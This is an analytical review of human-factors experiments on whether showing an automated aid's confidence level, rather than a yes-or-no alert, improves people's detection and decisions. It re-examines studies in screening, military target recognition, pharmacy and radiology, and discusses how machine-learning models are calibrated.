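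The fourth level, amber, could not have helped a perfect user, because amber alerts were right exactly half the time. It helped real participants by changing how they responded to yellow alerts. They had acted on nearly a quarter of yellow alerts when 29% of these were right, but they acted on almost none once the fourth level was added and only 18% were right.

Designers often set a low alert threshold because a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a missed fault had been five times as bad as an unnecessary repair, participants should have acted on every alert, including the yellow ones. The colours would then not have helped a user who always made the best choice. They might have made actual performance worse, because about six of the 34 yellow alerts that people ignored in the four-level system signalled real faults.

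The idea of graded alarms goes back to *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a signal. A simulated monitoring system told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily require more attention.

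According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarm in that experiment improved decisions about the signal when the tracking was difficult, but did not affect the tracking itself. The difficulty came from the competing task, so the result may only show that a graded alarm helps busy people decide when to interrupt what they are doing. It doesn't show that confidence helps more when the signal itself is hard to detect, so it is not clear support for the common view that confidence displays help with difficult tasks.

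### When users have evidence of their own

A screener can inspect the bag herself, so a confidence level has to improve on her own judgement. *Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images*, a University of Haifa study, tested this with 12 expert analysts of radar images. Automatic target recognition software marked possible targets. In one condition, all the marks were plain ellipses. In the others, a number or one of three shapes showed whether the software's confidence was below 0.70, about 0.80 or over 0.90.

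The three kinds of mark made no major difference to hit rates, false-alarm rates or d′. The plain ellipses led to slightly fewer false alarms, but this difference was only borderline significant. The researchers still argue that confidence ratings would help in real work, though their results don't show this.

The analysts accepted fewer of the lower-confidence marks, whether or not these were correct, and the researchers take this as evidence that the analysts paid attention to the ratings. However, objects that the software was unsure about may also have looked less like targets to the analysts, who might then have rejected them just as often without seeing the ratings. A comparison with the same objects marked by plain ellipses would help separate the two explanations.

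In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) avoided this problem by assigning confidence labels at random within the aid's correct and incorrect recommendations. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. This is a selection task, so it provides only indirect evidence about finding targets. The aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. For about half the students, it also reported being "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they learned during training meant 90% and 60% confidence.

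Students with the labels and students without them were almost equally able to tell good recommendations from bad ones (d′ of 1.98 and 1.99, respectively). But students with the labels accepted the aid's recommendations more often when it was highly confident than when it was somewhat confident. They accepted 91% of correct recommendations at high confidence and 87% at the lower level, and they rejected 64% and 74% of incorrect ones. Because the labels were random, differences between the missions are unlikely to explain this shift.

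Even perfect use of the labels would have helped people only a little. For someone with a d′ of 2, it could raise accuracy from 87.3% to 88.8%. To achieve this, she would have to move her criterion from −0.20 when the aid was somewhat confident to −1.10 when it was highly confident. The students' average criterion moved only from −0.23 to −0.53, about a third as far. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also showed no visible benefit from graded ratings when judging coloured dots.

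More detail about the aid's reasoning did help the students. When the display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. They could compare those scores with the information on the map and find the aid's mistakes, which a confidence label doesn't let them do.

McGuirl and Sarter's study of icing had a more positive result, but it compared updated confidence with overall reliability, so it can't show whether a graded alert is better than a yes-or-no one. Tatasciore and colleagues describe the updated display as a graph that showed pilots whether confidence was high, variable or low. Pilots who had it were less likely to follow the aid uncritically, which is consistent with their having fewer stalls.

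But many of these pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. If there are only two options and the advice is right 60% of the time, someone who always rejects it will be right only 40% of the time. The word "low" may encourage this mistake, because people can take it as a reason to do the opposite instead of checking more carefully.

### The subway X-ray experiment

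Zhou compared binary and graded messages in the simulated subway checkpoint, where each participant judged 100 X-ray images with each type of message. The graded messages split both the yes and the no answers into more and less confident ones, so they added information, unlike the middle level in the traffic alerts.

Performance did not differ significantly between graded and binary messages when the aid was 70% or 80% reliable. At 90%, participants did significantly worse with graded messages (average d′ of 1.87) than with binary ones (about 2.84). The aid alone had a d′ of 2.56. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and binary alarms for more reliable ones, but the experiment supports only the second recommendation, because graded messages were not significantly better at any level of reliability.

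The loss at 90% is also surprisingly large. If people don't lean towards yes or no, such a fall in d′ means about 10 more errors per 100 images, but only 16 of the 100 images had a less confident message. Either participants made many more mistakes on those 16 images, or the new format also made them worse on images with confident messages.

The result could also be due to chance, because each reliability group had only six people, and one or two unusual participants could have changed it considerably. Zhou recruited 21 students but analysed only 18 datasets, and explains the exclusion of only one student. The participants were also students, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item, far more than at a real checkpoint.

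### Levels that guide a search

Confidence can also help people decide where to look first. Suppose an image contains one target and the aid marks six places, with chances of 50%, 20%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% that the target is there. Someone who checks them in random order will inspect 3.5 places on average to find the target, while someone who checks them from most to least likely will inspect about 2.1. Yes-or-no alerts would mark all six places the same way, so users couldn't tell from the alerts which place to check first.

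In *Making Unreliable Automation Useful* (2002), St. John and Manes tested an aid that graded locations by how likely they were to contain a target. Participants searched more accurately with the graded marks than with yes-or-no marks. But according to Swanson, the graded marks helped only when the aid was reliable, and they complicated people's route through the image.

The most detailed evidence comes from seven online experiments in Kneusel and Mozer's *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016). Their graded highlighting becomes stronger as an image classifier's confidence rises, so users don't have to read a number or remember a code.

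In the cleanest comparison, 41 people had 15 seconds per trial to find ten 2s in an array of 100 handwritten digits. In the graded version, digits were darker the more likely a simulated classifier rated them to be 2s. In the binary version, digits rated above 50% likely were dark and the rest were pale. People found targets faster with graded shading, although the classifiers were weak, with a d′ between 0.75 and 1.25. The advantage was small to medium. Both versions changed only how dark the digits were, so the advantage probably came from the extra levels of shading and not from a more attractive design.

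In the later experiments, people looked for a McDonald's restaurant in satellite photographs. A neural network's output appeared either as a red tint of varying strength or as red boxes around places that scored above 50%. An image typically had six boxes.

| | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks per image, restaurant always present | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Restaurants found, with a buzzer after wrong clicks | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
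| Restaurants found, no feedback until the final answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| d′, no feedback until the final answer | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

The second and third rows come from separate groups of 90 people. When a buzzer sounded after each wrong click, people could keep guessing, so searching in a better order helped them find more restaurants. The experiment without immediate feedback is a stricter test of detection. The graded tint again helped people find more restaurants, but the difference in d′ between tint and boxes was marginal (p = 0.057). Both kinds of highlighting also led to more false alarms than no highlighting. In the experiment with the buzzer, people spent an average of 11.3 seconds on images without a restaurant when they had the tint, compared with 9.6 seconds when they had boxes.

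A graded display can also help people find targets just below the threshold. A restaurant that the network scored at 45% had no box but could still have a visible tint. In the experiment with the buzzer, people found significantly more of the restaurants scoring below 50% with the tint than with boxes. This matters because people using ordinary cues may neglect unmarked areas. However, the tint looked different from the boxes, so the satellite experiments can't show how much of the benefit came from the extra levels of confidence.

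Kneusel and Mozer also cite experiments by Cunningham and colleagues (2016), who put rings around clusters of coloured dots. Rings shaded to reflect the aid's confidence helped more than rings that were either present or absent.

### Numbers, words, colours and highlighting

Few of these experiments compared different ways of showing the same confidence level. The Haifa analysts did about equally well with numbers and shapes. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, the three-level alert interfered with steering mainly when it used colour, not a voice. That difference may have more to do with steering while watching a second display than with how to show confidence on an image.

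None of the experiments compared a percentage with graded highlighting, so the better results for highlighting could come from its format or from the tasks researchers tested it on. A percentage beside each of six boxes also ranks them, but the user has to read the numbers before she knows where to start.

### What separates the positive results from the null ones

The clearest benefits appeared when a confidence level helped people make a choice that a plain alert left open. In the chemical plant, they had to decide which alarms to ignore, since many were false. On the satellite photographs, they had to decide where to look first. A confidence level had less to add when people could check for themselves. Haifa's analysts could examine the images whose marks they were judging, and the students choosing vehicles could compare the aid's recommendation with the map.

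This explanation fits most of the results, but it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways. It doesn't account for the sharp loss in the subway experiment. We also can't infer from it how the benefit changes with difficulty, because these comparisons of graded and binary aids did not vary how hard a target was to see while holding the aid's confidence constant.

Students in the vehicle experiment responded to confidence in the right direction but too weakly, so the null results also don't show that people ignore it. Even a perfect response would have gained them little. A rating of 82% may therefore make only a slight difference to a screener with one red box in front of her, but the same rating on one of six boxes in a crammed bag could save her several wasted inspections by showing her which box to check first.

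## Experiments that vary both confidence and difficulty

To test whether a confidence score helps on difficult images and hurts on easy ones, researchers have to vary both the score and the difficulty in one experiment. A few studies have nearly done this, but their designs have gaps that affect the answer.

### What a direct test needs

A complete test has six conditions, in which people judge easy and difficult images alone, with an aid that gives only a verdict, and with the same aid when it also shows its confidence. At each level of difficulty, the effect of showing confidence is the difference between the two aided conditions. The common reading concerns how this effect changes with difficulty.

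Suppose researchers compare no aid with an aid that shows a confidence score, but don't test the aid without the score. The aid with the score lowers accuracy from 93% to 91% on easy images and raises it from 69% to 80% on difficult ones. The table adds two invented sets of results for the missing condition. They lead to opposite conclusions, so the experiment can't confirm the common reading, even though its results appear to fit it.

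| Percentage correct | Easy images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 93 | 69 |
| Aid with a score | 91 | 80 |
| Aid without a score, if the common reading is right | 94 | 76 |
| Aid without a score, if the reverse is true | 88 | 84 |

If people shown only the verdict would have got 94% on easy images and 76% on difficult ones, adding the confidence score lowers their accuracy by 3 points on easy images and raises it by 4 on difficult ones. If they would have got 88% on easy images and 84% on difficult ones, the verdict causes the loss on easy images, and adding the score reverses part of that loss but also reduces the gain on difficult images.

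If an experiment leaves out the unaided condition, researchers can measure what the confidence score adds, but not whether people would do better without the aid.

These experiments also have to test whether the score's effect differs between easy and difficult images. A significant benefit on difficult images and a non-significant effect on easy ones don't show that the two effects differ. In the baggage example, perfect use of scores added 2.0 percentage points on crammed bags and 0.8 on tidy ones, compared with a yes-or-no aid. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 1.2-point difference, an experiment would need about 175 people, each judging 100 bags in each of the four aided conditions. This assumes chance errors on individual bags are the only source of variation. If scores did harm on easy images, the difference would be larger and a smaller experiment could detect it.

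Ideally, the aid should be equally accurate on easy and difficult images and show the same mix of high and low confidence scores on both. Otherwise, the score's effect could change because the aid got worse rather than because the images got harder for people. Neyedli and colleagues varied the aid's reliability with their combat displays, but that doesn't test the effect of difficulty.

Researchers also need to report hits, false alarms and response times separately, so readers can distinguish a loss of sensitivity from slower responses or a shift in criterion.

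### Spain's target-detection experiment

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) had 115 students search simulated radar images for an enemy soldier or vehicle. Enemies faced left and friends faced right. Each image appeared for one second, and most participants then saw a message from an aid before answering yes or no. Participants gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong one. Spain excluded nine people who gave the same answer every time, leaving 80 with the aid and 26 in an unaided control group.

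Each participant judged 96 moderately distorted images and 96 severely distorted ones. Half of the aided participants read that their aid was an expert system from a leading military research firm, already in use in the Middle East. The others read that theirs was a novice system from a small college, with a limited database, though the two aids performed identically.

The message always said that a target could be present and gave a confidence of 75%, 50% or 25% as a number and a coloured bar. At each confidence level, exactly that percentage of the images had a target. Another quarter of the images had no message, and half of these had a target.

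No condition showed the message without a confidence score. The wording was the same every time, so the message alone would have given participants no information. A version without scores would have needed a yes-or-no verdict. The experiment therefore compares high stated confidence with low, but doesn't measure the effect of showing a score rather than none.

The table shows how participants responded to each level.

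| Stated confidence | Trust in the diagnosis (1 to 5) | Images on which participants reported a target | False-alarm rate | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.49 | 36% | 36% | +0.26 |
| 50% | 2.57 | 54% | 48% | −0.09 |
| 75% | 3.07 | 75% | 63% | −0.54 |

Trust was significantly higher at 75% than at 50%, but barely differed between 50% and 25%. Many participants said the aid was wrong at the two lower levels. But 25% was as informative as 75%, because it meant that three in four images had no target. Participants reported far fewer targets at 25% than at 50%, so they used this information even though they distrusted it.

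Participants who thought they had an expert aid trusted it more (2.92 versus 2.50) and reported targets more often (58% versus 52%). On severely distorted images, they reported a target 82% of the time when the aid's confidence was 75%. Spain calls this over-compliance because the analysis treats reporting a target on 75% of those images as ideal. That ideal is probability matching, but someone who can see nothing in the image should always report a target when the aid's confidence is 75% and never when it is 25%.

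That strategy would have worked well here. Participants started with 100 points, and someone who used it on a set of 96 images without looking at them would have finished with about 124. Aided participants averaged 109 on severely distorted images and 127 on moderately distorted ones. The scores imply that they were right 55% and 64% of the time, so even the easier, moderately distorted images were hard.

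The false-alarm rate rose with confidence, which Spain also treats as a drawback, but the number of false alarms fell. The rates in the table work out to six or seven false alarms at 25% confidence and about four at 75%, because 18 of the 24 images at 25% had no target, compared with only six of the 24 at 75%. Participants were right to say yes more readily when a target was likely, and they should have gone further. On moderately distorted images, where their d′ averaged about 0.6, their criterion moved from +0.30 at 25% to −0.51 at 75%, while the ideal criterion moves from +1.83 to −1.83.

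### The interaction in Spain's results

The effect of stated confidence on d′ depended on image quality (p = 0.001). On moderately distorted images, d′ fell from 0.79 at 25% confidence to 0.64 at 50% and 0.45 at 75%. On severely distorted images, Spain reports that d′ rose with confidence. Spain concludes that confidence information can help when people are very uncertain but harms performance when detection is easy, and compares this with Maltz and Shinar's result for cues.

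This result comes closest of any in these experiments to the common reading, but it supports that reading only weakly. The rise on severely distorted images is tiny. All the d′ values for these images lie between −0.10 and 0.06, so participants could hardly tell targets from non-targets at any level of confidence. The order of the values is also uncertain, because other figures for severely distorted images in the same table contradict Spain's text.

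d′ falls more on moderately distorted images, but a lower d′ within one confidence level doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. Someone who says yes to every image at 75% confidence has a d′ of 0 on those images but is still right 75% of the time. Participants' average d′ and criterion at that level imply that they were right about 67% of the time. Each image disappeared before the confidence score appeared, so the score couldn't have changed how carefully participants looked. They may sometimes have ignored what they had seen and followed the aid, which would lower d′ at 75% but could still be sensible.

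The comparison with the control group has a similar weakness. Average d′ was 0.29 with the aid and 0.31 without it, but this doesn't establish that the aid was useless. The 0.29 is close to the average of the separate values for each confidence level, and such an average leaves out the benefit of shifting the criterion between levels. Suppose someone who can't see any of the targets reports them on 82%, 64% and 41% of images at the three levels, as participants with the "expert" aid did on severely distorted images. Across all three levels, she finds 69% of the targets and raises false alarms on 56% of the other images. Her combined d′ is about 0.36, although her d′ within each level is 0.

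*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), a shorter report on the same task, gives false-alarm rates for 41 participants, including their rates on images without a message. These rates allow a better comparison of how far confidence shifted people's answers.

| | No message | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately distorted | 36% | 26% | 40% | 63% |
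| Severely distorted | 57% | 41% | 58% | 81% |

A confidence of 50% carried no information, and false alarms were about as common as with no message. Raising the displayed confidence from 25% to 75% increased the false-alarm rate by 37 percentage points on moderately distorted images and 40 points on severely distorted ones. Participants therefore gave the score about the same weight at both levels of distortion. A user who weighed the evidence perfectly would have relied on the score much more for severely distorted images, where the user's own evidence was weaker.

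### Friend or enemy in virtual reality

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), soldiers in virtual reality used camouflage to judge whether a figure walking towards them was a friend or an enemy. The figure appeared 50 or 75 metres away in a street. The researchers varied how similar friends and enemies looked by blending the two sides' camouflage patterns, so that a uniform was 51%, 65% or 100% friendly or enemy. The soldiers also watched nearby windows for a civilian.

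In one block of trials, the display showed only a box around the figure. The other two blocks added a bar or a row of ten dots above the box to show the estimated probability that the figure was an enemy. An estimate of 75% filled three quarters of the bar or eight of the dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

The plain box did not show whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, so the bar and the dots added both a judgement and its uncertainty. No condition showed the word "enemy" without a probability. Spain's experiment likewise had no condition in which the aid appeared without a score.

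The researchers analysed data from 29 of the 36 soldiers who took part. Participants misjudged 48% of figures in 51% uniforms, 30% in 65% uniforms and 27% in unblended ones. They made more errors when the figure started farther away (40% versus 30%). Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that the display affected the overall error rate, although they had predicted that the displays would improve accuracy and that the dots would work best.

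The displays seemed to change which errors people made on unblended uniforms, the easiest to tell apart. The table shows the percentage of "enemy" answers and the percentage of "friend" answers that were wrong. The rows for all answers are calculated from these percentages, assuming that half of the uniformed figures were enemies.

| | Box alone | Bar | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near figures, "enemy" answers | 10 | 10 | 5 |
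| Near figures, "friend" answers | 34 | 27 | 28 |
| Near figures, all answers | 27 | 21 | 20 |
| Far figures, "enemy" answers | 18 | 39 | 33 |
| Far figures, "friend" answers | 38 | 39 | 37 |
| Far figures, all answers | 33 | 39 | 35 |

With near figures, participants were cautious about saying "enemy" whichever display they saw, and were usually right when they said it. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. With far figures, participants were still cautious when they saw only a box, but not when they saw the bar or the dots. The researchers conclude that soldiers trust such displays more when a target is hard to see.

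Greater reliance did not improve accuracy. On the same assumption, participants called 27% of the far figures enemies with the box alone, 43% with the dots and 50% with the bar. Their criterion shifted towards answering "enemy", and they made slightly more errors. If anything, the displays helped with near figures and hurt with far ones, which is the reverse of the common reading. These differences are very uncertain, though. The intervals are wide, and the one printed for "enemy" answers about far figures with the bar doesn't contain its own estimate of 39%.

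One possible explanation is that the display was least accurate when the figure was far away. Participants answered after an average of 3.3 seconds, so they often had to use early estimates. If so, the aid would have been least accurate on the figures that people found hardest to see, like the mammography software that missed most of the difficult cancers.

The experiment also can't show whether the displays slowed people down. A programming error added a variable delay of about a second to responses to far figures, so Gardony and colleagues did not analyse response times.

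### Labelling photographs

For *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people, far more than in the other experiments here. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group worked alone. The others saw an AI system's top label with its confidence, its top ten labels with their confidences, or a prediction set, which is a list of labels long enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, in this case 95%. A longer list means the system is less certain.

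People were less accurate with prediction sets than with the labels and scores on ordinary photographs, but did better with the sets on photographs that the researchers had altered with effects such as blur, snow or frost. The best way to present uncertainty may therefore depend on the image.

There are two reasons not to take this as evidence about confidence scores and human difficulty. First, the researchers classed an image as easy or hard by how well the AI system did on it, not by how well people did. Second, people may have done better with the sets because the sets included the right label more often, whether or not they paid attention to a set's size. Among the 20 hard altered photographs, the system's top label was right once, while the set included the right label 18 times. As in the two military experiments, nobody saw the top label without its score.

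### Pharmacists and radiologists

A trial with pharmacists included the condition that the other experiments lack. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. Everyone checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI system. Half saw only the system's advice, shown as checkmarks for matching features such as colour and shape. The other half also saw a histogram of the probability the system assigned to its identification.

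*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, which describes the same task with eye tracking, reports that the two aided groups saw the same pills. The unaided trials used different pills. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| | Bottles per 100 aided trials | Alone | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
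| Wrong pills, system says reject | 22 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Wrong pills, system says accept | 2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Right pills, system says accept | 60 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Right pills, system says reject | 16 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 93.1 |

Pharmacists with the histogram caught more of the wrong pills but also rejected more of the right ones. With wrong pills as the target, d′ calculated from the average rates was about 3.1 with the histogram, 3.0 with the advice only and 2.5 for pharmacists working alone. The criterion moved more, from +0.19 with the advice only to −0.11 with the histogram. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with the histogram, mainly because most bottles held the right pills. Per 100 bottles, the histogram group missed about one misfilled bottle instead of two, and wrongly rejected about six correct ones instead of three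 or four. A pharmacy might well prefer this trade-off, since getting the wrong medicine is worse for a patient than waiting for a second check.

Lester and colleagues emphasise that the histogram helped pharmacists avoid mistakes when the system wrongly advised them to accept a bottle. Each pharmacist received such advice only twice, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is 23 versus 25 correct decisions out of 30.

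The histogram group was also faster than the group with advice only, except when the system wrongly advised rejecting a bottle. Showing confidence therefore doesn't have to slow people down. But each group had only 15 people, and the histogram group was about seven years younger on average, which could explain some of the difference in speed.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that people diagnosing breast cancer took longer and agreed with the AI system less when its stated confidence was low. High confidence slightly reduced accuracy, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance on a system that was right about 80% of the time. However, over-reliance would be expected to increase agreement with the system, and high confidence did not significantly increase it.

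Wrong scores may do the most harm to people who find a task difficult. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed 15 synthetic breast-imaging cases with risk estimates that either fitted the case or contradicted it. Their management recommendations were right 84.0% of the time when the estimate fitted and 67.3% when it didn't. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%), so the overall figures imply that early-stage residents' accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%. The study compared good estimates with bad ones and used experience in place of difficulty, but it gives no sign that bad estimates most affect people who find a task easy.

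None of these experiments has all six cells with difficulty defined by how people perform. The pharmacist trial has three, and could add the others by using pill pairs that are easy or hard to tell apart. Other pharmacists would first need to judge the same pairs alone, because the unaided trials used different pills. In radiology, a physical measure of the target could define difficulty in advance. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* classed a stroke as challenging if the damaged area was below 0.5 millilitres in the brain's posterior circulation, or below 1 millilitre in the anterior circulation within three hours of the first symptoms. Five doctors read 130 such cases and 120 others with and without an AI system. A third reading with the system's confidence hidden or added would separate the effect of the confidence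 score from the effect of the AI system's help.

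## Confidence scores from machine-learning models

In many experiments so far, the researchers decided how often the aid would be right at each level of confidence. When Spain's aid showed 75%, exactly 75% of the images had a target. A real machine-learning model calculates its own score, which may differ greatly from how often it is right. The model may also fail on the cases people find difficult. Either problem can cancel the benefit of showing the score.

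### Where the number comes from

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "knife" and "no knife". A neural-network classifier calculates a value for each category, then converts the values into positive numbers that add up to 1. If "knife" gets 0.82, the display shows 82%. Training adjusts the network until it gives high numbers to the right categories in the training examples. A network that fits those examples almost perfectly may also give very high numbers for new images, including ones it misclassifies. Li, Yang and colleagues note in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) that many models are overconfident and some are underconfident.

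A random forest, another common type of classifier, combines many decision trees. Its probability for an answer is roughly the share of trees that predict it, so it measures how much the trees agree. The trees can agree on a wrong answer because they all learned from the same data.

Some displayed percentages are not probabilities. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a random forest advised people whether to accept or reject loan applications. The researchers converted a measure of the model's uncertainty into a score from 0 to 100, and the advice they classed as low-confidence had scores between 9% and 43%. These scores can't be the probability that the advice was right, because the more likely of two options has a probability of at least 50%. A user who took 43% to be that probability would have done the opposite of what the model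 recommended.

Developers can recalibrate a model by testing it on cases with known answers that were not in its training data. If the model is right on 75% of the cases where it gives a score of 95%, the display can show 75% instead. This takes many cases, since even 100 cases at one score leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. In the loan study, none of the several methods tried significantly improved the model's calibration. Most methods also keep the cases in the same order when ranked by confidence, so if a model gives its wrong answers the same scores as its right ones, recalibration won't separate them.

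A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the cases by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Aid B, the invented example from the first section, showed confidence scores of 65%, 80% and 95% on equal numbers of bags but was right on 80% of each group. The gaps between its confidence and accuracy are 15, 0 and 15 points, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is the average, 10 points.

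Like a predictive value, a calibrated score depends on how common targets are. Suppose developers calibrate a model on a set of bags, half of which contain a weapon. In their tests, a bag scored at 95% has a 95% chance of containing a weapon (odds of 19 to 1). At an airport where 1% of bags contain one, a bag with the same score has about a 16% chance (odds of 19 to 99).

A language model writes text piece by piece, calculating a probability for each possible next piece. Developers can display the probability of the answer it gave, ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match, or have the model write a confidence estimate. A written estimate such as "I am 90% sure" is generated text, so it may not match either of the other figures or the model's accuracy. The earlier results for early-stage radiology residents suggest that wrong confidence scores from a language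 model can cause serious harm.

### When 95% means 75%

Suppose a model reports a target in a tidy bag with 95% confidence, but is right only 75% of the time when it shows that score. The bag is harmless, and what the screener sees is ten times as likely to come from a harmless bag as from one with a target, so she would clear it if she were working alone. The displayed 95% means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a target, which makes the combined odds 1.9 to 1 in favour, and she stops the bag. If the display had shown 75%, or 3 to 1, the combined odds would have been 3.3 to 1 against a target, and she would have cleared it. She combines the evidence correctly in both cases, and makes a mistake only because the score overstates how often the model is right.

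The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on all the bags for which this model reports a target with 95% confidence. The calculation is again based on the assumption that the screener's and the model's errors are independent.

| | Alone | Believes the 95% | Knows that it means 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crammed bags (d′ = 1) | 69.1 | 75.2 | 77.7 |
| Tidy bags (d′ = 3) | 93.3 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

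The overconfident score still helps on crammed bags but does harm on tidy ones, which matches the pattern in the common interpretation. Miscalibration alone could therefore produce that pattern in an experiment, and the remedy would be to calibrate the score better rather than hide it.

Whether the result on tidy bags counts as harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. Of 1,000 such bags, 250 are harmless and 750 contain targets. Working alone, the screener would wrongly stop 17 harmless bags and miss 50 targets. If she believed the score, she would wrongly stop about 75 but miss only five targets, which an airport would probably prefer.

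People's weak response to confidence scores can reduce the harm from an inflated score. Bartlett and McCarley's participants shifted their criterion only about half as far as they should have. A screener who shifted hers half as far as a 95% score warrants would get 94.3% of the tidy bags right, almost as many as if she knew the true figure. A score that is too low is also less dangerous than one that is too high. If the model showed 60% when it was right 75% of the time, she would get 94.0% right, still more than she would working alone.

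### Errors that people and models share

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be of little use if the person and the model find the same cases difficult. The table below divides cases by whether they are easy or difficult for the person and for the model. Half the cases are easy for the model, which gets 95% of them right, and half are difficult, of which it gets 60% right. The first figure in each cell is the percentage a perfect user would get right if she saw the model's verdict without its score and knew that the model was right 77.5% of the time overall. The second is the percentage she would get right if she also saw the score.

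| | Easy for the model | Difficult for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult for the person (69.1 alone) | 92.2 → 95.0 | 66.8 → 70.5 |
| Easy for the person (93.3 alone) | 96.7 → 97.9 | 92.8 → 93.5 |

A model that shows its confidence score helps users most when a case is difficult for them and easy for the model, raising their accuracy from 69.1% to 95.0%. When the case is difficult for both, their accuracy rises only from 69.1% to 70.5%. A low score is useful mainly as a warning. Without it, users would give the model's weak verdicts as much weight as its strong ones and do slightly worse than they do alone.

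Shared errors shrink the benefit further. Suppose the person and the model are each right on 60 of 100 difficult cases. If they make errors independently, both are wrong on 16 cases, and someone who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right on 84. If both are wrong on 32 cases instead, that number falls to 68. A low score is meant to make the user rely on her own judgement, but on these cases that judgement is often wrong too.

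Such overlap seems likely because a blurred image contains less information for both a person and a model, and a knife lying edge-on to the X-ray beam may look like a thin line to both. The mammography software described earlier failed to mark 11 of the 15 cancers that readers found most difficult. However, a model that uses information people can't see, such as a scanner's measurements at two X-ray energies, could make fewer of the same errors as people.

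### Predicting incomes with a calibrated score

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* tested its two hypotheses about trust and accuracy on a prediction task, not a detection task. Online workers read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

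The 72 participants first practised on 20 cases, then judged 40. On each case they gave their own answer, saw the model's information and chose whether to keep their answer or use the model's. They gained five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. Half of them saw a confidence score, the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to use it without seeing it. For half, the model lacked information on marital status that the participants had. These three differences produced eight groups of nine people.

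The researchers checked that the model's probabilities matched how often it was right. They chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands, ranging from 50–60% to 90–100%, so a calibrated model should get about 75% of these cases right, and this one did. Without the model, participants averaged 65%.

Participants who saw the model's confidence scores used its answer more often than those who didn't (p = 0.035), mostly when its confidence was above 80%. Those who saw no scores used the answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Scores had this effect even when the prediction was hidden, so participants weren't simply accepting predictions that looked plausible. But showing the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final answers.

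The researchers attribute this to the same cases being difficult for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so their greater reliance on it changed few decisions. When its confidence was low, participants were unsure too. They were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so unless they could tell which of their own answers were right, they would have done best to use the model's answer every time.

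The experiment could also have missed a small improvement. With 36 people in each half, chance errors on individual cases alone would give the difference in accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A real benefit of about two points, which is what perfect use of the scores added in the baggage example, would often not be statistically significant.

Li and colleagues' later study used the same task, and its figures show roughly how many errors people and models share. The model was right 80% of the time, and participants alone were right about 64% of the time. If they had made errors independently, their answers would have matched in about 58% of cases. Among participants who received the model's advice before deciding, first answers matched the advice in at least 69% of cases. If those first answers were also right about 64% of the time, they were wrong in about 63% of the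 cases the model got wrong and 29% of the cases it got right.

Results can look better when the model is much more accurate than its users. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* contrasts its findings with a study by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which people alone were right 51% of the time and the model was right 87% of the time.

Anything that encouraged people to accept the model's answers would have raised their accuracy there, even if it didn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

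According to *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, that study showed people the model's accuracy, a measure of its overall reliability. The study is easy to misread as evidence about confidence scores, and Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, describe it as showing people the model's confidence.

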